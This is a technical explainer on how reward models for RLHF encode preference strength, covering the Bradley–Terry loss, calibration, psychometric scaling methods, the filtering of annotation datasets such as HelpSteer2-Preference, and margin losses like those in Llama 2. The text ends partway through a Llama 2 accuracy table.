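# Encoding preference strength in reward model training: margins, ordinal regression and plain pairwise comparison

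## How a reward model learns from pairwise comparisons

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores an AI system's answer with a single number. Developers train it to agree with the preferences of judges, who may be people or other AI systems, and then use its scores to train a language model. This technique is part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a family of methods for turning text predictors into assistants that follow instructions. The reward model's training data usually records which of two answers a judge preferred. Many datasets also record how much better the judge thought the preferred answer was, and some include numerical scores from a stronger "teacher" model. Researchers have proposed several ways to use this extra information in training, but none has become standard.

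### From a judgement to a score

A language model writes two answers to a prompt, such as a request to summarise a news article, and a judge picks one. Developers collect thousands of these comparisons and train the reward model on them. The reward model is usually a language model too. Lambert's *Reward Modeling* describes a common design in which a small extra layer converts the model's internal state at the end of the answer into one number. *OR Else* (2026) uses a small set-up, with a frozen one-billion-parameter Llama model as the base, about a million trainable parameters on top, and 8,000 preference pairs as training data.

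Once trained, the reward model replaces the judge. The policy (the language model that developers want to improve) writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The link between scores and judgements comes from a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r_w for the score of the winning answer and r_l for the score of the losing one. The difference r_w − r_l is the reward gap. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a judge prefers the first answer to the second is

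P = σ(r_w − r_l), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the recorded result:

loss = −log σ(r_w − r_l).

The slope of this loss with respect to the gap is −(1 − σ(r_w − r_l)). Each training step therefore pushes the winner's score up and the loser's score down, and the size of the push equals the probability the model gives to the wrong result. The push is close to 1 when the model is confidently wrong about a pair and falls to almost 0 when it is confidently right.

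| Reward gap | Implied chance that the winner wins | Loss | Size of the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.20 | 10% | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.41 | 60% | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| 2.20 | 90% | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |

The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. As Zhao (2026) shows in *From Approximation to Emergence*, adding a constant to the scores of all answers to one prompt doesn't change the loss, because the constant cancels in the subtraction. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt, so a score of 3 for a poem and a score of 1 for a piece of code do not show that the poem is better, unless something outside the comparisons ties the two prompts together. A single score is also not the probability that an answer is good. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026)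 points out that anyone who needs such a probability, for instance to decide when a system should refuse, has to fit a further step that converts scores to probabilities.

In the Bradley–Terry model, the zero point of the score scale is arbitrary, but the unit has a definite meaning. Doubling every score turns a gap of 2.20 into 4.39, which raises the implied probability that the higher-scoring response is preferred from 90% to almost 99%.

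### Three things that "strong preference" can mean

Preference strength, in the strict sense, is how much better a judge says one answer is than the other. People easily confuse it with preference probability, the share of judgements that would favour one answer over the other, and with the judge's confidence in the verdict.

The probability that a judge prefers one answer does not show how strongly judges prefer it. If two summaries are identical except for one spelling mistake, nearly every judge will pick the clean one, so the preference probability is close to 100%, but nearly every judge will also say the difference is slight. If somebody whose business has failed could receive either a blunt reply or a gentle one, half the judges may strongly prefer the blunt reply and half the gentle one. The preference probability is then 50%, though no judge found the replies close. In the repeated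 human ratings that *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) examines, judgements frequently fall into separate, polarised groups like these. Confidence can differ from both preference probability and preference strength. A judge who compares two proofs may be certain that a valid proof is far better than a flawed one, but unsure which of the two has the flaw.

With some datasets, one can measure how far annotators agree separately from how strong each says the preference is. MultiPref, a dataset of text comparisons used in the *ResponseRank* experiments (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025), has four annotations for each pair, and each annotator also marks the preference as slight or clear.

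The Bradley–Terry model represents only one of the three, the preference probability, and its reward gap is a transformation of that probability. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) gives one derivation, which treats the quality of each answer as a random quantity and the preference probability as the chance that one answer's draw exceeds the other's. Under this derivation, the gap measures the difference in quality relative to the noise in judging it. The spelling mistake produces a large gap because everybody notices it, while the blunt and gentle replies produce a gap near zero.

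### The magnitude in plain comparisons, and how training loses it

Even so, plain comparisons do carry a magnitude. Turning the Bradley–Terry formula round gives the gap that belongs to any preference probability p:

gap = log(p / (1 − p)).

If one answer beats another 60% of the time, its reward should be higher by log 1.5, or 0.41. If it wins 90% of the time, the gap should be log 9, or 2.20. A reward model that matched both win rates would give the second pair a gap more than five times as large as the first, even though no judge said how much better one answer was than the other.

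With repeated judgements, training finds these values. Suppose ten judges see the same pair and split six to four. The total loss is lowest where σ(gap) = 0.6, because there the upward push from six votes balances the downward push from four. More generally, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that, with enough comparisons, the estimated rewards converge to the true ones up to an additive constant. The error bound in that proof grows as the preference probability nears 0 or 1, so the gap is hardest to estimate for lopsided pairs. For example, changing a record from 99 wins in 100 to 100 in 100 raises the implied gap from 4.6 to infinity.

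Large preference datasets, however, typically hold one judgement per pair. This is a hard label, which records which answer won but not how strongly it was preferred. Without the four dissenting votes that held the gap at 0.41, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. The decline, shown in the table above, slows down, but the loss never reaches a minimum.

If a reward model already ranks every training pair correctly, doubling all its scores doubles every gap and lowers every loss without changing any ranking. Doubling them again has the same effect. Kaufmann and colleagues compare this to a classifier trained on perfectly separable labels, which tends to become overconfident. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) lists the drift of preference probabilities towards 1 among the common failures of Bradley–Terry reward models, and proposes a penalty term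 that keeps the best solution at a finite gap.

How far the drift goes depends on how freely the model can tell pairs apart. Suppose 100 training pairs each compare a longer answer with a shorter one, and the longer answer wins 60 times. A reward model whose only input is length fits the same gap to every pair, and that gap is 0.41. A large language model can distinguish all 100 pairs, so it can fit a gap of 5 in favour of whichever answer won each time, and its scores then no longer reflect the 60% win rate.

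Real reward models fall between these two. Neural networks give similar scores to similar answers, so a label on one pair also limits the score gap on similar pairs, which recovers part of the missing information about preference strength. Kaufmann and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with known qualities. Plain Bradley–Terry training produced gaps that correlated with the true differences, though less closely than gaps from a method that also used information about strength. Developers also stop training early to avoid overfitting, most commonly after a single pass through the data, according to Lambert. Penalizing large weights has a similar effect.

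These measures keep the gaps finite, but they also help determine how large the gaps are. Two teams could train on identical judgements, stop at different points and end up with scores on different scales. There is also no obviously right time to stop. On MultiPref, Kaufmann and colleagues got better accuracy on held-out pairs after two passes than after three, but the third pass improved results on an outside benchmark.

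### Calibration and its measures

A reward model is calibrated when the preference probabilities implied by its reward gaps match the observed frequencies. *RewardUQ* (2026) defines this formally as the condition that, for every p, the first answer should win in a fraction p of the pairs to which the model gives a preference probability p. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, illustrate the idea with 100 predictions made at 80% confidence, of which 80 should be right.

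The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. An evaluator sorts held-out pairs into bins by the model's confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. Suppose 200 pairs fall into two bins of 100. In the first, the model's confidence is 60% and it agrees with the judge on 58 pairs. In the second, its confidence is 95% and it agrees with the judge on 75. The gaps are 2 and 20 percentage points, so the expected calibration error is 11 points, while accuracy over all 200 pairs is 66.5%.

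Most of that error comes from the scale of the gaps. Dividing every gap by 2.7 changes the two confidences to about 54% and 75%. This lowers the calibration error to roughly 2 points and leaves accuracy at 66.5%, because no ranking changes. A reward model can thus rank responses well even when its probabilities are poorly calibrated, and a simple rescaling after training sometimes removes much of the calibration error.

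In tests of reward models, accuracy and calibration are partly correlated. LeVine and colleagues tested a single small open reward model from 2023 on pairs of summaries and found 72.3% accuracy with a calibration error of 14.5%. Translating the summaries into other languages lowered accuracy to 65.7% and raised the calibration error to 20%. Translating only the prompts lowered accuracy to 70.3% but reduced the calibration error to 10.8%. In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) compared the reward models on a recent benchmark and found that better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate. The correlation was strong but imperfect, and it was weakest for mathematics and for instructions with exact constraints. They suggest that a small mistake in such tasks makes the whole answer wrong, so confidence is a poorer guide to correctness.

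Good calibration does not guarantee that reward gaps reflect preference strength. A reward model could give the higher-scoring response in every pair a 70% chance of being preferred, be right 70% of the time, and have no calibration error. Its reward gap would be 0.85 for every pair, whether the difference between the responses was trivial or serious.

A model's reward gaps can also match the grades well while its probabilities are badly calibrated. Suppose a model has gaps of 0.5, 1 and 2 on pairs that judges graded slightly better, better and much better. Multiplying the gaps by five leaves their agreement with the grades unchanged but raises the implied probabilities from 62%, 73% and 88% to 92%, 99.3% and 99.995%. If the first set was calibrated, the second is badly overconfident. For this reason Kaufmann and colleagues propose a separate measure, the Pearson distance correlation, which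 correlates the size of the predicted gaps with the size of the true differences and ignores both the overall scale and the direction of each preference. Real datasets don't record the true differences, so outside simulations researchers have to use a stand-in such as stated grades.

### Accuracy, benchmarks and direct preference optimization

Most evaluations of reward models report pairwise accuracy rather than either of these measures. Pairwise accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the judge's choice. Random guessing would score 50%, and accuracy varies widely between models. In *DualEval* (2026), a proprietary reward model agreed with the human judges on 74% of coding pairs and a public one on 57%.

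*ConsistRM* (2026) describes RewardBench, a widely used benchmark, as having 2,985 test items in four groups (chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning). In its successor, RewardBench 2, the model mostly picks the best of four answers. RM-Bench tests whether a reward model can detect subtle differences in content and whether style affects its scores. A reward model could double all the gaps between its scores without changing its pairwise accuracy, so a method that improves only the size of the gaps may not change leaderboard results.

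Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It uses the same logistic loss, but an answer's score is a multiple of the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the policy and its probability under a fixed reference model. Nearly the same questions about preference strength therefore apply to DPO.

### What happens to strength labels in practice

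Annotators increasingly grade how strongly they prefer one answer to another. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites scales that run from "negligibly better" to "significantly better", and says current methods "largely ignore" the grades. Lambert likewise says the most common practice is to reduce the grades to a chosen and a rejected answer. A slight preference and a strong one then enter the loss in the same form.

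*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (April 2026) still presents a single score and the pairwise Bradley–Terry loss as the standard recipe, and *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (October 2026) trains its reward models the same way, on winners and losers. Besides the degree of preference, a bare label leaves out which qualities of the answers decided the preference. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) objects to the Bradley–Terry approach because it lacks this information about qualities.

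Some reward models don't use the Bradley–Terry design. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) trains a generative reward model, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The training data kept a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 for each answer and a ranking from 1 (the first answer is far superior) to 6 (the second is far superior). The paper cites several studies in which generative models generalise better than Bradley–Terry ones, but Lambert finds that they tend to trail existing reward models on reward-model benchmarks.

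Developers who want a single-score reward model to learn from grades of preference strength have mostly altered the Bradley–Terry loss by hand, as Meta did with the fixed margins in Llama 2. Afsharrad and colleagues instead learn the boundaries between grades from the data.

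## What people report when they say how much better one answer is

Datasets usually store a judge's view of how much better one answer is as a number, such as 3 for "much better" and 1 for "slightly better". Training methods that use preference strength often do arithmetic with these numbers, and whether that arithmetic makes sense depends on what the numbers measure. Psychologists have worked on the same problem since at least the 1920s, for example when measuring the quality of handwriting, which, like the quality of an answer, has no physical unit.

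### Distance inferred from disagreement

The psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), proposed a way to measure such qualities without asking anyone for a number. Judges only say which of two specimens is better, and the distance between the two is estimated from how often the judgements conflict.

Thurstone started from the observation that a person's impression of a specimen varies. The same page of handwriting looks a little better on some occasions than on others, and the judge picks whichever specimen makes the better impression at that moment. Two specimens of similar quality often change places, while two very different ones hardly ever do. In symbols:

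S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ · √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

Here S₁ and S₂ are the specimens' positions on the quality scale, σ₁ and σ₂ are the spreads of the impressions they make, and r is the correlation between the two impressions when a judge forms them together. The term x₁₂ is the number of standard deviations on a normal curve that corresponds to the observed proportion of judgements in favour of the first specimen.

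In the simplest version, all the spreads are equal and r is zero, so the distance is 1.41 times x₁₂, in units of the spread. A specimen that wins 60% of the time is 0.36 units ahead, and one that wins 90% of the time is 1.81 units ahead, about five times as far. Replacing the normal curve with a logistic one gives the Bradley–Terry model.

The simple version fails when the spreads differ. Thurstone's *Equally Often Noticed Differences* gives an example with three specimens. Impressions of B vary 1.5 times as much as impressions of A, and impressions of C vary 1.5 times as much as impressions of B. Judges prefer B to A and C to B equally often, 71% of the time, but the distance from B to C is 50% greater than the distance from A to B.

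Reward models face the same difficulty if some prompts are harder to judge than others. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) write the preference probability as σ((r₁ − r₂)/q), where r₁ and r₂ are the two answers' rewards, σ is again the logistic function and q is the amount of noise for that prompt. Choices alone reveal only the ratio, so a small reward difference that judges see clearly can produce the same choices as a large one they see poorly.

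Thurstone's law applies primarily to one person who judges each pair many times. Applying it to a group whose members judge each pair once also requires assuming that impressions across the group follow a normal curve. Thurstone thought this assumption was safe unless the group was "split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular features. The judges in the earlier example, who disagree over blunt and gentle replies, are split in this way.

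### Asking for the amount directly

In the 1950s the psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens promoted a more direct method, magnitude estimation. An observer gives each stimulus a number proportional to how strong it seems. If the first light gets a 10, a light that seems twice as bright gets a 20. Stevens found that reported strength grows roughly as a power of the physical intensity, with an exponent that depends on the kind of stimulus.

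Thurstone's method fails when judgements are unanimous, but magnitude estimation still works. Everyone judges a floodlight brighter than a candle, so Thurstone's method gives an infinite distance between them. With magnitude estimation, an observer can still say that the floodlight seems fifty times as bright. However, the result depends on how people use numbers. Researchers can compare reports of brightness with light meter readings, but they have no such instrument for the quality of an answer.

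Rating scales are also direct, but the judge chooses from a short list of categories, such as "slightly better", "better" and "much better" for rating differences.

The numbers behind such labels are quantities only under certain conditions. One condition is that the labels concern a single attribute. Thurstone (1929), in *The Measurement of Psychological Value*, listed this among the postulates of measurement and remarked that one number cannot describe a person completely, any more than a count of its legs can describe a table. A judge who weighs accuracy in one pair and tone in the next is using two scales. A higher grade must also mean a bigger difference, which is enough for ranking pairs by strength.

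Arithmetic on preference labels is valid only if the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 2 to 3 and differences add up: if A beats B by 1 and B beats C by 2, A should beat C by 3. A ranking alone doesn't guarantee either property. Pooling labels also requires every judge to use the same unit on every prompt.

Two judges can agree on which answer is better in every pair and still use the strength labels differently. If one says "much better" for any clear improvement and the other keeps it for serious errors, they will often choose different labels even when they feel the same difference between two answers. They may also disagree because they feel different amounts, for instance if one cares more about accuracy and the other about style. The labels look the same in both cases. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, argue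 that numerical strength scores are poorly calibrated in practice, and prefer to ask judges which of two preferences is stronger.

### The reliability of rating scales

Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, compared a rating scale with best-worst scaling by having crowdworkers judge how positive or negative the same 3,207 English words and short phrases are. For the rating scale, twenty workers scored each term from −4 to 4. For best-worst scaling, workers saw four terms at a time and picked the most positive and the most negative, which settles five of the six comparisons among the four. A term's score was the percentage of times workers picked it as most positive minus the percentage of times they picked it as most negative. Each method used about 64,000 judgements.

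To measure reliability, Kiritchenko and Mohammad split each method's judgements into random halves, computed scores from each half and correlated the two rankings. The correlation was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for the rating scale. Best-worst scaling reached 0.95 with 30% as many judgements. The gap was much wider for difficult items. On 83 positive phrases that contain a negation, such as "nothing wrong", the correlation was 0.79 for best-worst scaling and 0.17 for the rating scale.

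Some of the noise came from individual workers changing their minds. Workers rated 180 of the terms twice, a few minutes to a few days apart, and gave a different rating 37% of the time. The changes averaged 1.27 points and were more common after longer intervals. Kiritchenko and Mohammad also list known differences between people, such as a tendency to favor one part of the scale.

The experiment measured whether results repeat, not whether they are correct. It also compared rankings, so it is better evidence about the order of items than about the distances between them. Reading four long answers at once is far harder than reading four phrases. However, best-worst scaling had its largest advantage with five or fewer judgements per term, and few preference datasets have more than that for each pair.

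### Decision time as a sign of strength

Judges may also reveal the strength of a preference without reporting it. Psychologists have found that people decide quickly when they have a strong preference and slowly when the options are close. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses this relationship to learn preferences from fewer choices. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) points out that timing a judge also costs almost nothing.

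The usual theory is the drift-diffusion model, in which evidence builds up randomly over time until it reaches a boundary and the person decides. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses a version in which the evidence drifts at a rate equal to the reward gap and the boundaries are at ½ and −½. The probability of choosing the first answer then equals the Bradley–Terry probability, and the average decision time is tanh(gap/2) / (2 × gap).

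| Reward gap | Preference probability | Average decision time, relative to a gap of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.41 | 60% | 99% |
| 2.20 | 90% | 73% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 39% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 20% |

In this model, decision time adds almost no information for close pairs but remains informative for lopsided ones, where nearly every choice goes the same way. For example, increasing the gap from 5 to 10 barely changes the preference probability but halves the decision time.

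Decision times have so far helped more in simulation than with real judges of text. With simulated times, Kaufmann and colleagues matched plain Bradley–Terry training using 61–83% of the data. Real times from MultiPref did not help, even though the researchers compared each annotator's times only with one another. They suggest that the signal was obscured because the recorded times also covered grading the preference, judging separate qualities and giving reasons.

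The same experiment tested two other signals. Using the annotators' "slight" and "clear" labels raised the score on RewardBench 2 by 0.6 percentage points over plain Bradley–Terry training, which could easily be chance (p = 0.41). Using the level of agreement among the four annotators raised it by 3.0 points, making agreement the most useful signal in this test. Agreement is closer than a stated degree of preference to what Thurstone used, because it reflects preference probability. The comparison is a little uneven, however, because agreement draws on four judgements per pair and a stated degree on only one.

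### How Nvidia collected the HelpSteer2-Preference labels

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes a public dataset of graded preferences that Nvidia collected and then used to compare several kinds of reward model. Scale AI, a data-labelling company, supplied the annotators. They read a prompt and two answers, rated each answer separately on five-point scales for helpfulness and other qualities, and then chose one of seven options to compare the two. Six of these run from "Response 1 is much better" (−3) to "Response 2 is much better" (3), and the seventh is that neither answer is valid. There was no option for a tie, because Wang and colleagues wanted annotators to look closely at small differences instead of avoiding a choice. Three to five annotators judged each task independently.

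Under the written guidelines, annotators should choose "much better" if one answer is correct and the other isn't, and "better" if both are correct but one is clearer or better formatted. "Slightly better" is for minor differences and matters of personal preference. If two answers are otherwise equal, annotators should pick the shorter one.

Shared definitions probably make the labels more uniform, but the grades these definitions produce aren't additive. If answer A is clear and correct, B is correct but less clear, and C is wrong, then under the guidelines A beats B by 2, B beats C by 3, and A beats C by 3. On an additive scale, A would beat C by 5. The lowest grade can also mean a small real difference, a matter of taste, or a forced choice between equals. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some annotation responses have no underlying preference, and forced choices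 are a likely source of these.

Wang and colleagues measured agreement before and after cleaning the data, using quadratic-weighted Cohen's kappa. This statistic is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and it weights each disagreement by the square of its size.

| Stage | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Raw labels | 0.489 |
| After keeping the three most similar labels per task and dropping the 10% of tasks where these still spanned more than 2 points | 0.843 |
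| After also dropping the 22% of tasks whose average label rounded to 0 | 0.878 |

These steps left 7,118 pairs. Together the two rules for dropping tasks removed about 30% of them.

They also guarantee that the remaining labels agree on the winner. Because annotators could not choose 0, three labels that span at most 2 points can disagree on the winner only if each is −1 or 1. Their average is then a third of a point from zero, so it rounds to zero and the task drops out.

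Two judges can get a high kappa just by agreeing on the winner. Suppose they always choose the same winner, favour the first and second answers equally often, and each pick one of the three grades at random. Their kappa would be about 0.86 if −1 and 1 count as two points apart, or 0.77 if they count as neighbouring categories. Judges with a kappa of 0.878 can therefore still disagree often about how much better the winner is.

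### What the filtering removes

Losing the deleted tasks would do little harm if they were mostly mistakes. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the unfiltered annotations of MultiPref and of HelpSteer2, the set of separate ratings that Nvidia collected alongside these preferences. For HelpSteer2, they inferred each annotator's preference from the difference between the two ratings. Kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. After setting aside pairs where annotators reported only ties or slight preferences, annotators disagreed about the winner in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators significantly preferred one answer while others significantly preferred the other.

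Zhang and colleagues then read samples of the disputed pairs and recorded the causes, often more than one per pair. The most common was disagreement over how long and detailed an answer should be, which contributed to 38% of the disputed MultiPref pairs and 44% of the HelpSteer2 ones. Unclear prompts contributed to about a fifth in each dataset. Errors in the answers, which annotators can miss or weigh differently, contributed to 14% in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Much of the disagreement that looks like noise therefore reflects real differences in taste or interpretation.

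Filtering removes many of these pairs, along with their evidence that the right reward gap is sometimes close to zero. Keeping the pairs may not be enough, though. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models predicted similar gaps for disputed and agreed pairs, even after training on every individual annotation.

Filtering can also make strength labels look more informative than they are. Khorasani and colleagues tested whether strength predicts agreement in HelpSteer3-Preference, a larger successor with the same seven options and 2-point rule. They hid one annotator's label, kept the cases where the others agreed on the winner, and checked whether the hidden label matched their choice. It did 96.35% of the time when the others' average strength was between 1 and 1.5, and 100% when it was higher. They conclude that strength labels carry relevant information, but note that the test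 doesn't show that the labels are equally spaced or calibrated.

The 100% figures, however, result from the filter. Nvidia's dataset page lists individual preferences from up to three annotators per pair, after outliers were removed. Under the 2-point rule, a −1 can remain alongside two 1s, but not alongside a 1 and a 2. The filter had already removed any dissent from a stronger majority, so agreement there would have been perfect whatever the raw labels were.

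### Stated preferences and separate ratings

Annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference also rated each answer separately, and their stated preferences correlated at 0.90 with the difference between the two helpfulness ratings. A rating difference of 3 or 4 points accompanied 93.4% of the strongest preferences. The annotators were consistent, but this is weak evidence that they were accurate, because they gave the ratings and the preference in the same task.

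When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, 45.5% of pairs still showed a consistent preference. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues take this as evidence that direct comparison separates answers more finely than five-point ratings do. This is plausible, since two answers can both deserve a 3 without being equally good, but some of the consistency could be chance. The cleaning keeps the three most similar labels, so extra annotators make chance agreement more likely. Three annotators who see no difference and choose at random all pick the same answer 25% of the time. With four annotators, at least three agree 62.5% of the time, and with five, at least three always agree. Annotators were also told to pick the shorter of two tied answers, which would produce agreement on pairs they consider equal.

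### Differences between groups of judges

In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), preferences from annotators supplied by Scale AI cluster near −2 and 2, while those from annotators supplied by a company named Translated cluster near 0. The Scale AI group worked on general, scientific and coding prompts, and the Translated group worked on prompts in languages other than English.

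Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may train its annotators, openly or not, to give firmer judgements. They also suggest that the multilingual prompts may be easier, because they come from ShareGPT, a collection of early ChatGPT conversations, and that easier prompts could produce smaller differences between answers. Neither explanation fits all the data by itself. Labels for the coding prompts cluster near −2 and 2, although those prompts also come from ShareGPT, and Scale AI's annotators also labelled HelpSteer2-Preference, where labels cluster near 0.

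If a developer trains on the grades as amounts, a reward model would tend to learn larger gaps for coding answers than for answers in Korean. That would be right if the coding answers really did differ more in quality, but not if one company's annotators simply use stronger words for the same difference in quality. More labels from the same annotators would not fix this error, because a shared habit doesn't average out as random noise does.

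This problem does not affect the direction of a preference. A judge who inflates every grade still picks the same winners, so a plain Bradley–Terry loss stays the same. Direction is less reliable for disputed pairs and slight preferences, where the choice may be a matter of taste or close to random.

A developer can partly correct reported preference strength by comparing each judge's grades only with that judge's other grades, as Kaufmann and colleagues did on MultiPref. This removes fixed differences in how people use the scale. It does not help when a judge applies the scale differently from day to day, like the workers who changed 37% of their repeated ratings.

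## Requiring a minimum gap between the winner and the loser

One way to use a strength label is to ask the reward model for a larger gap wherever the judge reported a larger difference. The amount asked for is the margin, m, which developers subtract inside the Bradley–Terry loss:

loss = −log σ(r_w − r_l − m).

A developer might set m to 3 for "much better" and 1 for "slightly better". A "much better" pair with a gap of 4 then has the same loss as an ungraded pair with a gap of 1.

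### How a margin changes the push on each pair

With a margin m, the loss pushes the winner's and loser's scores apart with strength 1 − σ(gap − m), so a larger margin means a stronger push at every gap.

| Reward gap | Push with no margin | Push with m = 1 | Push with m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.20 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| 2.20 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.12 |
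| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.0001 | 0.0009 |

The margin m is only a soft minimum. The push to widen the gap is still 0.5 when the gap reaches m, and it fades gradually after that. Under hard labels, gaps therefore still grow without limit, but the margin changes how large each one gets before training ends. If training stopped when every pair had the same remaining push, each gap would equal its margin plus a constant, and the gaps for "much better" pairs would be exactly 2 points larger than those for "slightly better" pairs. The score gaps would then reflect the preference grades on a scale the developer chose.

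A margin also differs from a weight, which multiplies a pair's loss by a fixed factor. A margin of 3 multiplies the gradient by 1.1 when the loser scores 2.20 higher than the winner, by 1.9 when the scores are equal, and by about 18 when the winner already scores 5 higher. The relative increase is largest for pairs that need no correction. *AMaPO*, which trains policies directly on preference pairs, similarly criticizes existing margin designs for continuing to train on correctly ranked pairs and correcting misranked ones too little.

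Margins and weights are easy to confuse because their names overlap. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* uses the name "Bradley-Terry loss with margin" for a formula that weights the loss, multiplying it by 1, 3 or 10. Nvidia tested both margins and weights on its HelpSteer2-Preference grades.

### What a margin does to calibration

Suppose many judges compare the same two answers, a share p of them prefer the first, and the margin is m whichever answer wins. Write Δ for the first answer's score minus the second's. The average loss is

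−p log σ(Δ − m) − (1 − p) log σ(−Δ − m).

Votes for the first answer push Δ up with total force p(1 − σ(Δ − m)), and votes for the second push it down with total force (1 − p)(1 − σ(−Δ − m)). The loss is lowest where the two forces balance. Clearing the fractions turns that condition into a quadratic equation in e^Δ, and its positive solution is

e^Δ = [(2p − 1) + √((2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)e^(−2m))] / [2(1 − p)e^(−m)].

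With m = 0 this reduces to p/(1 − p), the usual Bradley–Terry result, and the model is calibrated. With any positive margin, the best gap is too large for every pair except those with evenly split preferences. The table gives the implied preference probability, with the best gap in brackets.

| True preference probability | No margin | m = 1 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% (0) | 50% (0) | 50% (0) |
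| 60% | 60% (0.41) | 68% (0.73) | 91% (2.32) |
| 80% | 80% (1.39) | 90% (2.15) | 98% (4.10) |
| 90% | 90% (2.20) | 96% (3.10) | 99.4% (5.08) |

The inflation occurs because the push from any one vote can't exceed 1. In the 80% pair without a margin, the gap settles at 1.39, where each majority vote has a push of 0.20 and each dissenting vote has a push of 0.80. At that gap, adding a margin of 1 doubles the push from each majority vote to 0.40 but raises the push from each dissenting vote only to 0.92. The majority's combined push is now larger, so the gap grows until the two sides balance again.

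Even with unlimited judgements and perfect training, a reward model would assign a 98% preference probability to a pair on which judges split four to one, so this error doesn't come from too little data or from overfitting.

Margins also distort the relative sizes of the gaps. Without a margin, the gap for the 90% pair is more than five times that for the 60% pair, but with m = 3 it is little more than twice as large. A slight preference also becomes a large gap. At m = 3, a pair that splits 55 to 45 gets an implied probability of 83%.

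The calculation assumes that both sides report the same strength. If the 80% majority instead says "much better" (m = 3) and the dissenters say "slightly better" (m = 1), the best gap is 4.11, almost the same as when everybody says "much better". If the majority says "slightly better" and the dissenters say "much better", the best gap is 2.11. The majority's grade therefore almost entirely determines the gap in a lopsided pair. In an evenly split pair, however, the gap favors the side that reports the stronger preference. With margins of 3 and 1, the best gap is 1, half the difference between the margins, which implies a preference probability of 73% when the true one is 50%.

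Some developers might want a score that favours the answer with the more intense supporters, and that is a defensible target. The miscalibration then results from recording intensity as well as frequency. But the gap mixes the two in proportions set by m, and nobody can separate them by reading the gap.

### Why subtracting the margin afterwards does not help

When training uses a margin of 3, subtracting 3 from the learned gap before converting it to a probability does not recover the original preference rates. For the 80% pair, this gives σ(4.10 − 3) = 75%. For the 60% pair, it gives σ(2.32 − 3) = 34%, which reverses the preference. For the evenly split pair, it gives 5% for each answer.

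The two probabilities in that last case add up to 10% instead of 100%, so under the margin loss, σ(Δ − m) isn't the probability that the first answer wins a two-way contest. Ordinal regression can treat the remainder as the probability of a tie or a weaker grade, but the margin loss alone doesn't include such a model. Afsharrad and colleagues object to it for this reason, and say it is unclear what assumptions about how people grade would lead to the formula.

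An exact correction exists if m is the same for every pair and training has reached the optimum:

p = (1 + e^(Δ−m)) / (2 + e^(Δ−m) + e^(−Δ−m)).

For the gap of 4.10, the formula returns a preference probability of 80%. It fails when the margin varies with the grade, because a new pair of answers has no grade to determine m. Dividing all gaps by one number, the usual repair for overconfidence, works tolerably for small margins. At m = 1, the right divisor ranges from 1.8 for a pair with a 60% preference to 1.4 for one with a 90% preference. At m = 3, it ranges from 5.7 to 2.3, so any single divisor gives badly wrong probabilities for some pairs.

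### Meta's margins in Llama 2 and Llama 3

The best-known use of margins is in Llama 2, Meta's 2023 family of open models. Annotators chose the better of two answers and rated it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better/unsure. Meta collected about 1.4 million of these comparisons in 14 batches and trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety.

Meta tested two sets of margins on the helpfulness model. The next table gives the accuracy on held-out pairs of each grade, with the margin in brackets.

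| Annotator's grade | No margin | Small margins | Large margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 79.1% | 80.4% (1) | 80.7% (3) |
| Better | 66.9% | 67.3% (2/3) | 67.5% (2) |
| Slightly better | 59.8% | 60.4% (1/3) | 60.5% (1) |
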